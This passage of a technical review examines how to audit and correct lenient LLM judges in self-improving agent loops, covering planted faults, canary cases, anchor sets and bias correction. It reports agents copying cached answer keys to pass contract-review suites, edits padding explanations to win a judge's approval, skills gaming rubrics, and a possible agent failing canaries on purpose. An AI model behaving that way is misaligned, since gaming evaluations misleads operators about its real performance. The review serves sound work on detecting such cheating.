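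| What the operator wants to remove | Limit on α | Faults needed if none passes | Faults needed if one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill that always fails, under *Ratchet*'s rule | 0.45 | 6 | 9 |
| A skill with *p* = 0.25, under *Ratchet*'s rule | 0.27 | 10 | 16 |
| A skill with *p* = 0.40, under *Ratchet*'s rule | 0.08 | 35 | 56 |
| A skill that always fails, under *SkillMentor*'s 5% rule | 0.05 | 59 | 93 |

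These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the 50 faults consist of ten kinds with five examples each, and the judge's verdicts on faults of the same kind have a correlation of 0.5. The 50 faults then provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.07 to 0.44. Testing 50 different kinds of fault would therefore give a much more precise estimate than testing several versions of a few kinds.

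An alternative is to have people label ordinary outputs. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of human-labelled outputs, then use those rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. However, a good agent's ordinary outputs contain few natural faults. If one output in ten is bad, people would have to label about 590 to find 59 failures.

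### Which faults to plant

A judge can catch one kind of fault and miss another. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark for engineering reasoning, planted one defect in each of 120 correct solutions. Half the defects were one-digit errors in an intermediate value, and the other half misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digit. Each judge graded the altered and original steps separately, and a defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original.

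Each of the four judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors, so α for these defects was roughly two-thirds or higher. If the label "Other" also counts as a catch, the best judge caught 33 of 60, and its α was still 0.45. The benchmark's deterministic checks caught none of these defects.

An average α can hide such a weakness, so an operator should calculate α separately for each kind of fault. This multiplies the number of faults the audit needs.

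The judge's known mistakes are a good guide to which errors to plant. When Wang and colleagues had another model regrade their judge's marks, most of the unsupported full marks were on items that required recalculating a number. For market reports, this suggests planting wrong totals and growth rates as well as invented figures. If a stricter grader exists, the operator can instead compare the two graders on outputs without planted errors, as Zhang did with unit tests.

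### Are planted faults easier to catch?

Planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones, which would make the judge look stricter than it is. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) describes a test that was probably too easy. The researchers had language models rewrite skills over many rounds, and an LLM judge labelled each item of the original skill as kept or lost. As a check, they replaced the rewritten skill with one written for a different task, so every item should have counted as lost. Two judges wrongly labelled only 1.3% and 1.5% of the items as kept.

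On the skills that the model had actually rewritten, the main judge and a second judge disagreed on 12.8% of the labels, so at least one of them was wrong on 6.4% or more. The errors could have been in either direction. Noticing that a skill belongs to another task is easier than deciding whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing.

Natural failures also vary in difficulty. Sun and colleagues' computer-use judges passed a much larger share of failures on the harder runs, so an operator who planted only easy faults might measure a low α and then deploy the judge on harder work.

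Planted faults can also be harder to catch than natural ones. A faulty copy has one error in an otherwise good report, while a naturally bad report may have several. If the judge detects each error independently with a probability of 0.3 and fails any report in which it detects one, it passes 70% of reports with one error but only 24% of reports with four. The audit can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the judge catches bad reports, and the best check on it is a smaller sample of natural failures that people have confirmed.

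The material around a fault can also affect whether a test reveals it. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), LLM auditors tried to trace planted defects to the step in a chain of model calls that had introduced them. The record they received sometimes contained a field with a wrong suggestion. Removing this field from chains run by GPT-4.1 Mini raised one auditor's success rate by 41 points and another's by 38. For one type of defect, the rate was 16.3% with the field and 63.6% without it.

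When the suggestion was correct, removing it lowered the first auditor's success rate by 15 points. The auditors seem to have relied on the suggestion whether or not it was right. This reliance is a reason to leave the agent's own account in the planted copies. If the agent normally ends its reports with a confident summary and the operator removes that summary for the audit, the judge may catch faults it would miss in the learning loop.

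### Planting a bad skill

The defect-injection audit tests only the judge. By the same logic, researchers could test the whole retirement process by planting a skill that causes failures and checking whether the agent retires it. The numbers below are calculations from *Ratchet*'s published rule, not experimental results.

The operator plants the bad skill in a copy of the agent, so that it can't affect real work or the records of other skills. The skill might tell the agent to take every figure from the wrong year. A person or another trusted check first confirms that reports written with the skill fail, because a capable model may ignore an obviously bad instruction. The operator then makes the router choose the skill until it has had the 100 trials the rule requires. The agent in the coding experiment attempted 100 tasks per round, so this would take one round.

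A test with a single planted skill can mislead. If α is 0.20, the agent almost certainly retires a skill that always fails. If α is 0.50, which is too high for the rule to retire any skill in the long run, the skill's record still has an 18% chance of falling below the cutoff by luck at the first check. With five planted skills, each tested on separate trials, the chance that all five are retired by luck is about 1 in 5,000.

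The planted skill has to cause failures, not just be useless, because on easy tasks *Ratchet*'s rule would keep an empty skill even with a perfect judge. A skill that always fails is a lenient test, so to find out whether the agent removes mildly bad skills, the operator needs to plant some with true pass rates of, say, 0.25 and 0.40.

The operator must also check how the skill was removed, because cap eviction may remove the planted skill from a full library even though retirement has stopped. If the skill survives, the cause may be the judge, a log that loses failures, or a rule that miscounts trials. Also running the defect-injection audit helps separate these explanations. If the judge proves strict but the skill still survives, the fault is probably elsewhere in the loop.

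The same approach works for other corrections. An operator could test a retry loop by inserting a wrong answer, or a selection gate by submitting an edit that deletes the instructions. PROCTOR's early prototype would have failed the second test, because its gate promoted a prompt with no scoring rubric.

To test rollback, the operator could temporarily install a slightly worse skill library. A library that fails every task would be too easy a test, because a lenient judge that misses gradual decline may still detect a sudden collapse.

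### Canary cases

The idea of a canary case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* came from an accident. One of Vansh Wahi's test suites had 47 cases on commercial contracts. Because of a mistake in one case, the expected answer was to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation of the rules. No honest analysis of the contract would produce that answer.

The agents that had read cached answer keys nevertheless passed all 47 cases. Such an agent would list the files in its working directory, open the saved results, find the expected answer for its current case and copy it. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the same skill passed 68.1% of the cases. Five other suites had the same problem:

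| Test suite | Cases | Pass rate with saved answers | Pass rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

PROCTOR now deliberately includes such cases. Wahi calls them canaries, after the security practice of planting a credential nobody has a reason to use. If an agent scores 100% on a suite with a canary, the system checks for leaked answers before accepting the result or adopting a change. One canary per suite is enough, and it can reveal cheating by a method the operator hasn't thought of.

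Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) make broader use of impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. They change the unit tests of coding problems to contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

An alarm that goes off only on a perfect score can catch leaked answers, but it would rarely detect leniency. With a true pass rate of 68% and α = 0.5, the observed pass rate would be about 84%, and the chance of passing all 47 cases would be well below 1 in 1,000. The operator should therefore check the verdict on the canary itself.

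A single canary is a weak test of the judge's leniency. If the judge passes 20% of defective outputs (α = 0.20) and its errors are independent, one canary has a 20% chance of passing, while the chance that at least one of ten passes is 89%. A set of canaries serves as a small defect-injection audit within the regular test suite.

A canary for leniency also needs a different design from Wahi's, because a judge that passes an agent that ignores the full stop contradicts the answer key but is arguably right. For the report-writing agent, a better canary would ask for a company's exact sales when the files contain no sales data. A report should pass only if it gives a figure that the data supports, which is impossible here. If the judge passes a report with an invented figure, the operator has found a false pass of the kind that keeps bad guidance in use.

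Canaries may stop working once the agent learns them. Wahi notes that an agent with a sufficiently selective exploit could fail the canary on purpose, though he has not observed this. A canary could also pass without any leak. An honest agent always fails it, so if it is among the training tasks, the system's failure analysis will keep receiving it, and the system might eventually write an instruction to report the full stop. Keeping canaries out of the training cases and replacing them regularly would reduce both problems.

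### Can the judge solve the task itself?

*Competence, Not Accuracy* proposes a different test for judges that work without an answer key. It measures how often the judge can solve the tasks it will grade. The paper models such a judge in three steps:

1. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, its competence.
2. If its answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers.
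3. The judge passes the agent's answer if it matches its own.

A right answer then passes with probability *c*, so β is 1 − *c*. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake, so α is (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1). The paper measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers by the AUC. This is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the model,

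AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β) / 2 = ½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1))

The term 1 − α − β is Youden's index, which also determines the direction of learning in Rad and colleagues' analysis. It is positive only if *c* is above 1/*k*, the chance of guessing the right answer, so a judge that does no better than guessing on a four-option question can't grade answers to it.

The basic model predicts that judges will be too strict. With four options and *c* = 0.6, β is 0.40 and α is only 0.13. For free-text answers, two independent wrong answers almost never match, so α is close to zero. But real judges are often lenient. The paper's extended model suggests this is partly because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which raises α. If a judge with *c* = 0.6 shares half of the agent's wrong answers, its AUC falls to 0.55 and α is 0.50, which is high enough to stop *Ratchet*'s rule from retiring anything.

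Better-than-chance competence is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The model also leaves out judges that pass an answer because it is long or sounds confident. It doesn't apply to judges with a rubric or outside evidence either, because checking a report's figures against the data is easier than writing the report.

To test the model, the researchers recorded a judge's scores while an agent improved its skill document. A verifier with the correct answers decided which changes to keep, so the judge did not influence the process. The agent used Claude Haiku, and the judges were Claude Sonnet and Haiku.

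| Task | Judge | Solved by the judge alone | Highest AUC predicted | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

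When Sonnet graded research mathematics, it did no better than guessing, as the model predicts for a judge that can barely do the task. But on factual questions, Haiku was clearly a worse grader than Sonnet even though it solved more of them, perhaps because the answers it graded were also Haiku's.

Haiku's result on graduate science exceeds the predicted maximum, possibly because the same questions are hard for both the agent and the judge. A judge that gives low scores to hard questions will appear to recognise wrong answers even if it ignores the answers themselves. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this effect, and it lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.86 to 0.74. This comparison wasn't possible for the science questions because the agent answered each one only once. Haiku's result may also be high because reading the agent's reasoning helped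 it find the answer.

Four judges from other model families showed a similar pattern. They solved 8–21% of the mathematics problems, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57, and 33–80% of the factual questions, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. But MiMo-7B solved 42% of the four-option science questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and its AUC was only 0.47. An operator who tested only competence would have approved it even though its verdicts carried no information.

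Published benchmark results are a poor substitute for measuring competence. Sonnet solved 84.0% of the science questions it answered, but 62.6% when unanswered questions counted as wrong. It solved 54.7% on a similar benchmark that was less likely to have been in its training data.

The researchers then let different judges decide which changes to keep. They called a judge "passing" if its AUC in the earlier test was reliably above 0.5.

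| Task | What decided | Final score | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Verifier | 90.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | Passing judge | 82.5% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Factual questions | Failing judge | 84.2% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Factual questions | Random choice | 87.5% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 36.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Failing judge | 23.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
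| Mathematics | Random choice | 35.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The passing judge accepted no harmful changes, which is the result that matters for a corrective mechanism. It also rejected many good ones, and its final score was slightly lower than those of the failing judge and random choice. The test may therefore predict what kind of mistakes a judge makes but not how well the agent performs. Even this is uncertain, because there were only three runs per condition on factual questions and two on mathematics.

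The main obstacle is that the diagnostic needs answer keys. An operator can measure a judge's competence on questions from the same field that have them, but the researchers have not tested whether that predicts its performance on open-ended work. The operator of a report-writing agent could reject a judge that scores low, but would still need to run the defect-injection audit on one that scores high.

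### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a small collection of items with trusted labels that an operator keeps out of the learning loop. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues use one to control an agent that develops its own evaluator as well as its skills. The evaluator combines small detectors, each looking for a particular drawback in an output. The system searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. It then tests the result on an anchor set that the search never uses.

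The separate set is necessary because a detector can easily match ten items by chance. There are 1,024 ways to label ten items as good or bad. If a search tried 1,000 detectors that labelled items at random, the chance that at least one matched all ten labels would be about 62%. A match on items the search did not use is much better evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on programming, database queries and report writing. Skills developed with the evolved evaluator improved 88–110% as much as those the same loop developed with correct verdicts or, where none were available, with the best existing rubric. When the researchers removed the anchor-based safeguards, the evaluator collapsed into what they call a "vacuous detector". If such a detector finds no faults, it passes every output and α is 1.

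But the anchors weren't the only protection. After the independent judge detected that the report-writing skills were gaming the rubric, the researchers added one detector to fix this. Another judge then preferred the new reports to those from before the evolution in 77% of the pairs it decided. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with correct answers, because the verdict again came from an LLM judge.

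A small anchor set can reveal a collapse, but it can't establish that α is low. Suppose five of ten items are bad and the evaluator catches all five. At 95% confidence, α could still be as high as 0.45, which is *Ratchet*'s limit for a skill that always fails. Catching ten out of ten bad items would only establish that α is below about 0.26. Checking the same items repeatedly doesn't improve the estimate, though it can reveal that the evaluator has changed.

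The anchor set also loses its independence if developers adjust the evaluator after each failure until it passes. Wahi encountered this when he tuned a judge on 15 code directories. Its exact agreement with the reference scores reached 80% on those directories but was only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

### Errors in the audit

An audit can produce false results, particularly when a language model carries it out. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that looks for programming tasks whose tests a wrong program can pass. A language model then writes more tests to catch such programs. Three of the 11 tasks the system marked for repair were false alarms.

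The repairs were often faulty too. When the researchers ran the new tests on solutions they knew to be correct, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected them, so using these tests would have replaced false passes with false fails.

An LLM judge did not reliably catch the problem. In 61 cases that execution could decide, it classified a new test as blocking a wrong program, but running the test confirmed only 31 of them. In one configuration without the check against correct solutions, the judge counted seven of the eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, while execution confirmed one. An operator relying on the judge's results would have thought most of the false passes were gone.

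Wang, Bianchi and colleagues measured the errors of an agent that inspects benchmark tasks, including their graders, in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). Under a strict standard, the agent caught 63–83% of the known problems in three benchmarks. Only 41–58% of its findings matched a known problem, but the lists of known problems were incomplete, so some of the other findings were probably genuine. Experts reviewed 11 findings that were missing from one of the lists and fully confirmed 8. Such an agent can help find suspicious tests, but someone still has to verify each finding before changing the grader.

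Simple mistakes in the set-up can also make a sound judge look useless. In an early version of the experiment in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, the judge received only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, without the text of the option. It therefore couldn't tell whether the answer was right, and its scores seemed to carry no information.

Two controls would catch many such mistakes. One is to include in the audit a few outputs that any working judge should fail, such as an empty report, and a few that it should pass. If the judge gets these wrong, the operator should first check what the judge received. The other is to have someone who doesn't know the judge's verdict confirm that a sample of the planted faults really harm the report, since the audit would otherwise count it as an error when the judge correctly passes a report with a harmless fault.

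The table compares the tests. The costs are for the smallest useful version of each.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect-injection audit | A judge that passes the planted kinds of fault | Natural faults of other kinds, and errors elsewhere in the loop | From 6 to 59 planted faults if none passes, depending on the rule |
| Planted skill | A loop that doesn't retire a bad skill, whatever the cause | Which part is at fault, and milder or more persuasive bad skills | About 100 trials per skill on a copy of the agent |
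| Canary case | Leaked answers and, with enough suitable cases, leniency | Agents that fail the canary on purpose, and most leniency if there is only one canary | One or more cases per test suite |
| Competence test | A judge that can't do the task it grades | Mistakes that judge and agent share, and bias towards style | A set of questions with answer keys |
| Anchor set | An evaluator that has collapsed or changed | Moderate leniency, if the set is small | Ten or more trusted labels that stay outside the loop |

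## How can a learning loop keep correcting itself when its judge is biased?

If an audit shows that a judge passes too many failures, the simplest remedy is a better judge. If none is available, an operator can correct the judge's counts, let other checks overrule the judge, give it evidence beyond the agent's own account, screen skills before the agent uses them, combine several judges, or limit how much bias can change the scores.

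### Correcting the counts

An operator who knows the false-pass rate α and the false-fail rate β can turn the observed pass rate *q* back into the true one:

*p* = (*q* − α) / (1 − α − β)

The judge in the first example passed 69 of the 100 reports written with the figure-inventing skill. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the corrected rate is (0.69 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 0.30, which is the true value, so *Ratchet*'s rule would retire the skill. The agent could instead leave the counts uncorrected and raise the cutoff. With this judge, a skill that truly succeeds 45% of the time has an observed rate of 0.735, so the agent would retire any skill with an observed rate at or below 0.735.

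Dividing by 0.30 also magnifies random error. After 100 reports, the standard error is about 5 points for the observed rate but 15 for the corrected one. Matching the precision of a perfect grader would take about eleven times as many reports. The error grows as α + β approaches 1, where the formula divides by zero. The table shows this growth for a skill with *p* = 0.30 and a judge with β = 0.1.

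| True α | 1 − α − β | 95% margin after 100 reports | Corrected rate if the operator's α is 0.05 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | ±14 points | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | ±20 points | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | ±30 points | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | ±74 points | 0.53 |

Collecting more reports shrinks the margin but not the error in the last column. An audit with 50 planted faults can easily misestimate α by 0.05, and in the bottom row an error of that size is enough for the agent to keep the skill.

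The correction also fails if α differs between skills and the operator uses an average. In the earlier example, the judge passed 10% of the failures from half of the bad skills and 60% from the other half. With the average α of 0.35, the formula corrects their observed rates from 0.325 and 0.70 to −0.04 and 0.54. These average 0.25, the true rate, so the correction looks right for the library as a whole, but the agent still keeps the half of its bad skills whose corrected rate is 0.54. An impossible value such as −0.04 suggests that the average doesn't fit, although it can also arise by chance.

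Measuring α separately for each skill requires trusted labels for every skill, and a judge can replace only some of those labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) examines methods that use a few trusted labels to correct a large number of a judge's verdicts. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. An estimate that requires 200 trusted labels without a judge would still require at least 100 with one, however many verdicts the judge adds. The reductions in the experiments were even smaller. This limit may often apply to self-improving agents, because developers tend to use the same or a similar model as agent and judge.

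A lenient judge may reduce the number of trusted labels needed by far less than half. With unlimited verdicts, the standard way of combining them with trusted labels reduces that number by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between verdict and truth. For the skill that invents figures, that correlation is about 0.30, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by about 9%.

### Letting mechanical checks overrule the judge

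A mechanical check can reject bad work without an estimate of α. In the same example, the judge passed 27 good reports and 42 bad ones. Suppose a program compares each figure with the data and overrules the judge on two-thirds of those bad reports. Only 41 passes remain, and the agent retires the skill. But a program that is too strict can make the agent retire good skills as well. If it also rejected half of the good reports, a skill with a true pass rate of 0.8 would be left with 40 passes, and the agent would retire it.

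PROCTOR, the prompt-rewriting system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives mechanical checks this power over proposed edits. Let *M* be 1 if an edit passes every mechanical check, let *T* be 1 if the Teacher (an LLM) approves it, and let *R* be the pass rate on the training cases. The system applies an edit only if

*M* = 1 and *T* = 1

and keeps it only if

*R* after the edit ≥ *R* before the edit

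The mechanical checks run first, and the Teacher can't overrule them. They reject an edit that does any of the following:

- adds too many examples
- changes too many instructions
- tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands
- breaks the prompt's structure or changes the required output format

The order also saves money. The mechanical checks cost almost nothing. On the largest test suite, one exchange between the models that diagnose, draft and grade an edit used about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), compared with about 45 million for running the suite.

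In about fifty rounds of editing, the system rejected or reversed 13 edits. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher grades the text of an edit, which doesn't show how the edited agent will behave.

Wahi acknowledges several other weaknesses. The Teacher is itself an LLM judge, and it reviews edits that another model wrote to get its approval. The drafting model gets up to three attempts and remembers the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to pass the Teacher's review without improving the prompt. The mechanical checks catch only what their programmer anticipated. They also drifted from the drafting model's instructions, which allowed four edits and three examples per round, while the checks rejected anything above two edits or one example. Wahi offers only a partial remedy for leniency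 and hasn't measured its effect.

The last condition of the rule also has a weakness, because *R* depends on verdicts. In the document-review suites, an LLM decides at least part of each case. One edit made the agent pad its explanations with terms the judge favoured, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. Such an edit passes every mechanical check and raises *R*, so only the Teacher could stop it.

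Wahi also tried to improve a judge directly. Four rounds of changes to its instructions, including tighter definitions to counter leniency, left its exact agreement with the reference scores at 42.6–46.3%, no better than the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, but the evidence for this fix is weak because the gain was only from 25 to 28 of 54 code directories in a single run.

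### Letting the evaluator inspect the world

A judge that reads only the agent's account of its work can't check whether that account is true. Park and Choi propose an evaluator that runs as a separate process and reads the results directly from databases, version history and web analytics. If nothing has improved, the evaluator writes a rejection file that the agent must read at the start of its next cycle.

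Park and Choi ran a sign-up experiment in which the evaluator accepted a change only if the simulated number of sign-ups rose. They used a network barrier to keep the agent away from the simulator and tested the barrier before every run. Each condition started at an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Highest average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
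| The agent's own claim | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The number of sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Part of this result follows from the rule, since a loop whose gate accepts only increases can't finish below its peak. The agent also received the number of sign-ups each change produced, which could have helped it find better changes. But when it received only the verdict, the final average was almost the same, at 110.0. With three runs per condition, the exact ranking is uncertain.

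The rule works this well only with a clean measurement. The simulator reused the same random draws in every cycle of a run, so chance couldn't hide an improvement or create a false one. On a real website with about 100 sign-ups a week, the count would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so an improvement of 7 would be hard to detect. The count must also measure what the operator wants, and this one rewarded removing a verification step.

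Reports rarely have such a count. It may take months to find out whether a market report led to a good decision. A more practical option is to give an LLM judge tools to check the data behind a report before it decides.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges with tools stick to the evidence they find. Four judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each case, then repeated this with an added note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Deterministic checks supplied the correct answers. Across five sets of tasks, false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

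In 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then followed the note anyway, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of these errors. These shares are approximate because language models classified the reversals. Both judges also reversed more verdicts when they investigated for longer, though difficult cases could account for both the longer investigations and the reversals.

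On four of the five task sets, notes that claimed failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that claimed success. False fails are less dangerous for retirement because they can't keep a bad skill from being retired. In a learning loop, however, the most common cue is probably the agent's own claim of success. The overall reversal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 18%. If the agent's claim made a judge with α = 0.10 pass that share of the failures it would otherwise catch, α would rise to 0.26. With β at zero, *Ratchet*'s rule would then retire only skills with a true pass rate up to 25%, down from 39%. The real effect could be smaller, because a note inside the agent's record moved verdicts about half as much as one in the judge's instructions.

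A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But notes can also be right, and with the instruction they corrected 12% of the judge's own mistakes, down from 30%. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against other cues.

Park and Choi's evaluator reached its verdict by comparing two numbers under a fixed rule, so a note could not have swayed it. Access to evidence therefore protects most when a fixed rule turns the evidence into a verdict. For reports, the judge would look up each figure and a program would compare it with the data.

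### Screening skills before use

Retirement acts only after a skill has had many trials. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead test skills before the agent can use them. Their agent works in a command-line environment and writes new skills after each round of tasks. A skill goes through two stages before it enters the active library:

1. Individual screening: the skill must have the required format, must not lower measured success on held-out tasks, and must pass an LLM's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.
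2. Joint selection: the system builds the library one skill at a time. It adds the skill that raises measured performance most and stops when no remaining skill raises it. This can exclude skills that are harmless alone but conflict with others.

The table shows the success rate on 50 tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46% of them.

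| Round | Without screening | Skills | With screening | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Leaving out the held-out test lowered the success rate by 10 points, joint selection by 8, the LLM review by 4 and the format check by 2. All these figures come from the tasks the agent used to write its skills, and each success rate has a 95% margin of roughly 15 points. On 200 simpler shell tasks from another benchmark, the screened library scored 69.0% and the unscreened one 65.5%, a much smaller difference.

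Shang and colleagues argue that skills must be screened before use because contamination is irreversible. The agent sees its existing skills when it writes new ones, so a flaw can spread to later skills and remain there after the original is deleted. Without screening, success fell by 12.3 points between rounds 3 and 5. Deleting the eight skills the researchers had identified as harmful recovered 1.7 points. Also deleting every skill descended from them raised the total recovery to 6.7 points.

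"Irreversible" is too strong, however. The unscreened library only grows, so deleting everything added after round 3 would restore the library that scored 62%. The agent would lose any useful skills from the last two rounds, as with any rollback. The experiment suggests that deleting individual skills, as retirement does, may not undo their damage even with a perfect judge. The evidence is thin, since a recovery of 1.7 points is only two or three runs in 150.

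The experiment also doesn't show what happens if the gate shares the judge's bias, because a deterministic checker decided whether each task succeeded. The held-out test compares runs with and without a skill, so equal leniency toward both only shrinks the measured difference. But a small difference is easy to miss with only 14 held-out tasks. Suppose the agent normally succeeds on half of these tasks and a harmful skill lowers that to 40%. The table shows the chance that this skill passes the held-out test, with one independent run per task in each condition.

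| Verdicts | Harmful skill passes | Skill with no effect passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 37% | 57% |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.1 | 51% | 59% |

With the lenient judge, the test hardly distinguishes the two skills. More runs would help, but screening already takes many. Testing 35 new skills in one round would take about 490 runs, compared with 150 for the round itself.

More runs would not filter out skills that make failures look better. The held-out test would probably admit such a skill, and joint selection would favour it because it appears to raise performance. The LLM review might also pass it, since advice to end a report with a confident summary, for example, contains no invented fact. A biased gate could therefore fill the library with skills that exploit the judge.

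### Using several judges

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a report passes only when both judges pass it, and each has α = 0.30 and β = 0.10. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation between their errors.

| Judges | Combined α | Combined β | *Ratchet*'s rule retires skills with a true pass rate up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
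| Two with independent errors | 0.09 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Two with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 39% |
| Two with identical errors | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |

The limit is 45% with a perfect grader, and a pair of judges whose errors are independent is slightly stricter than that grader. If both judges make the same errors, the second adds nothing.

A loop can also have one model audit another's reasoning instead of combining verdicts. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B was given multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular answer. A second model then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The researchers expected auditors from other model families to do well because their blind spots should differ from Qwen's. The table shows the share of correct final answers for three of the five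 auditors.

| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Distraction | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 |
| GLM-5 | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.715 |

When the cue was majority opinion, four of the five auditors made the result worse, although all came from other model families. Kimi-K2.5 had the lowest score as an auditor on that cue but the highest when it answered the questions itself (0.875). A judge's resistance to a bias is therefore a poor predictor of how well it corrects another judge.

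Wang and colleagues then selected an auditor for each type of cue, partly by testing the candidates on half of the questions. On the other half, accuracy averaged 0.884, compared with 0.824 when GPT-4o audited everything and 0.805 without an audit. The method requires knowing in advance which bias is present. Replacing the judge might work just as well, since Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 0.886 across the four cues on the full set of questions. The researchers designed the method for operators who can't replace their judge, for example because of cost or a supplier contract.

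### Limiting how far a bias can move the scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, leave the judge's biases in place but limit their effect on the scores. Their method has three steps:

1. Change the judge's input in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, for example by reformatting the answers.
2. Measure how far the scores move.
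3. Compress the scores towards a central value and add random noise.

Under the guarantee, a random change of the tested kind has a probability of at most δ of moving the adjusted scores by more than a tolerance τ. Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on a benchmark of 500 questions. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores correlated 61–99% with the original rankings.

The guarantee covers only biases that the operator has measured and unmeasured biases whose effect is no larger. It also concerns whether verdicts are stable, not whether they are accurate. A judge that passed every report would meet it, because reformatting would never change a verdict.

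The compression can even interfere with retiring skills. Suppose the method shrinks every pass rate's distance from 0.5 tenfold. A skill with an observed rate of 0.30 moves to 0.48, so a fixed cutoff of 0.45 would no longer retire it. The operator could move the cutoff to 0.495 to match, but without the noise the agent would then make the same decisions as before the compression. The noise doesn't limit the bias either, because the theorem sets only a maximum for the noise, and the guarantee holds with almost none.

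The measurement in the second step is more useful to an operator than the adjusted scores. If reformatting failed reports often makes them pass, the loop can keep a skill that makes the same format change without improving the reports.
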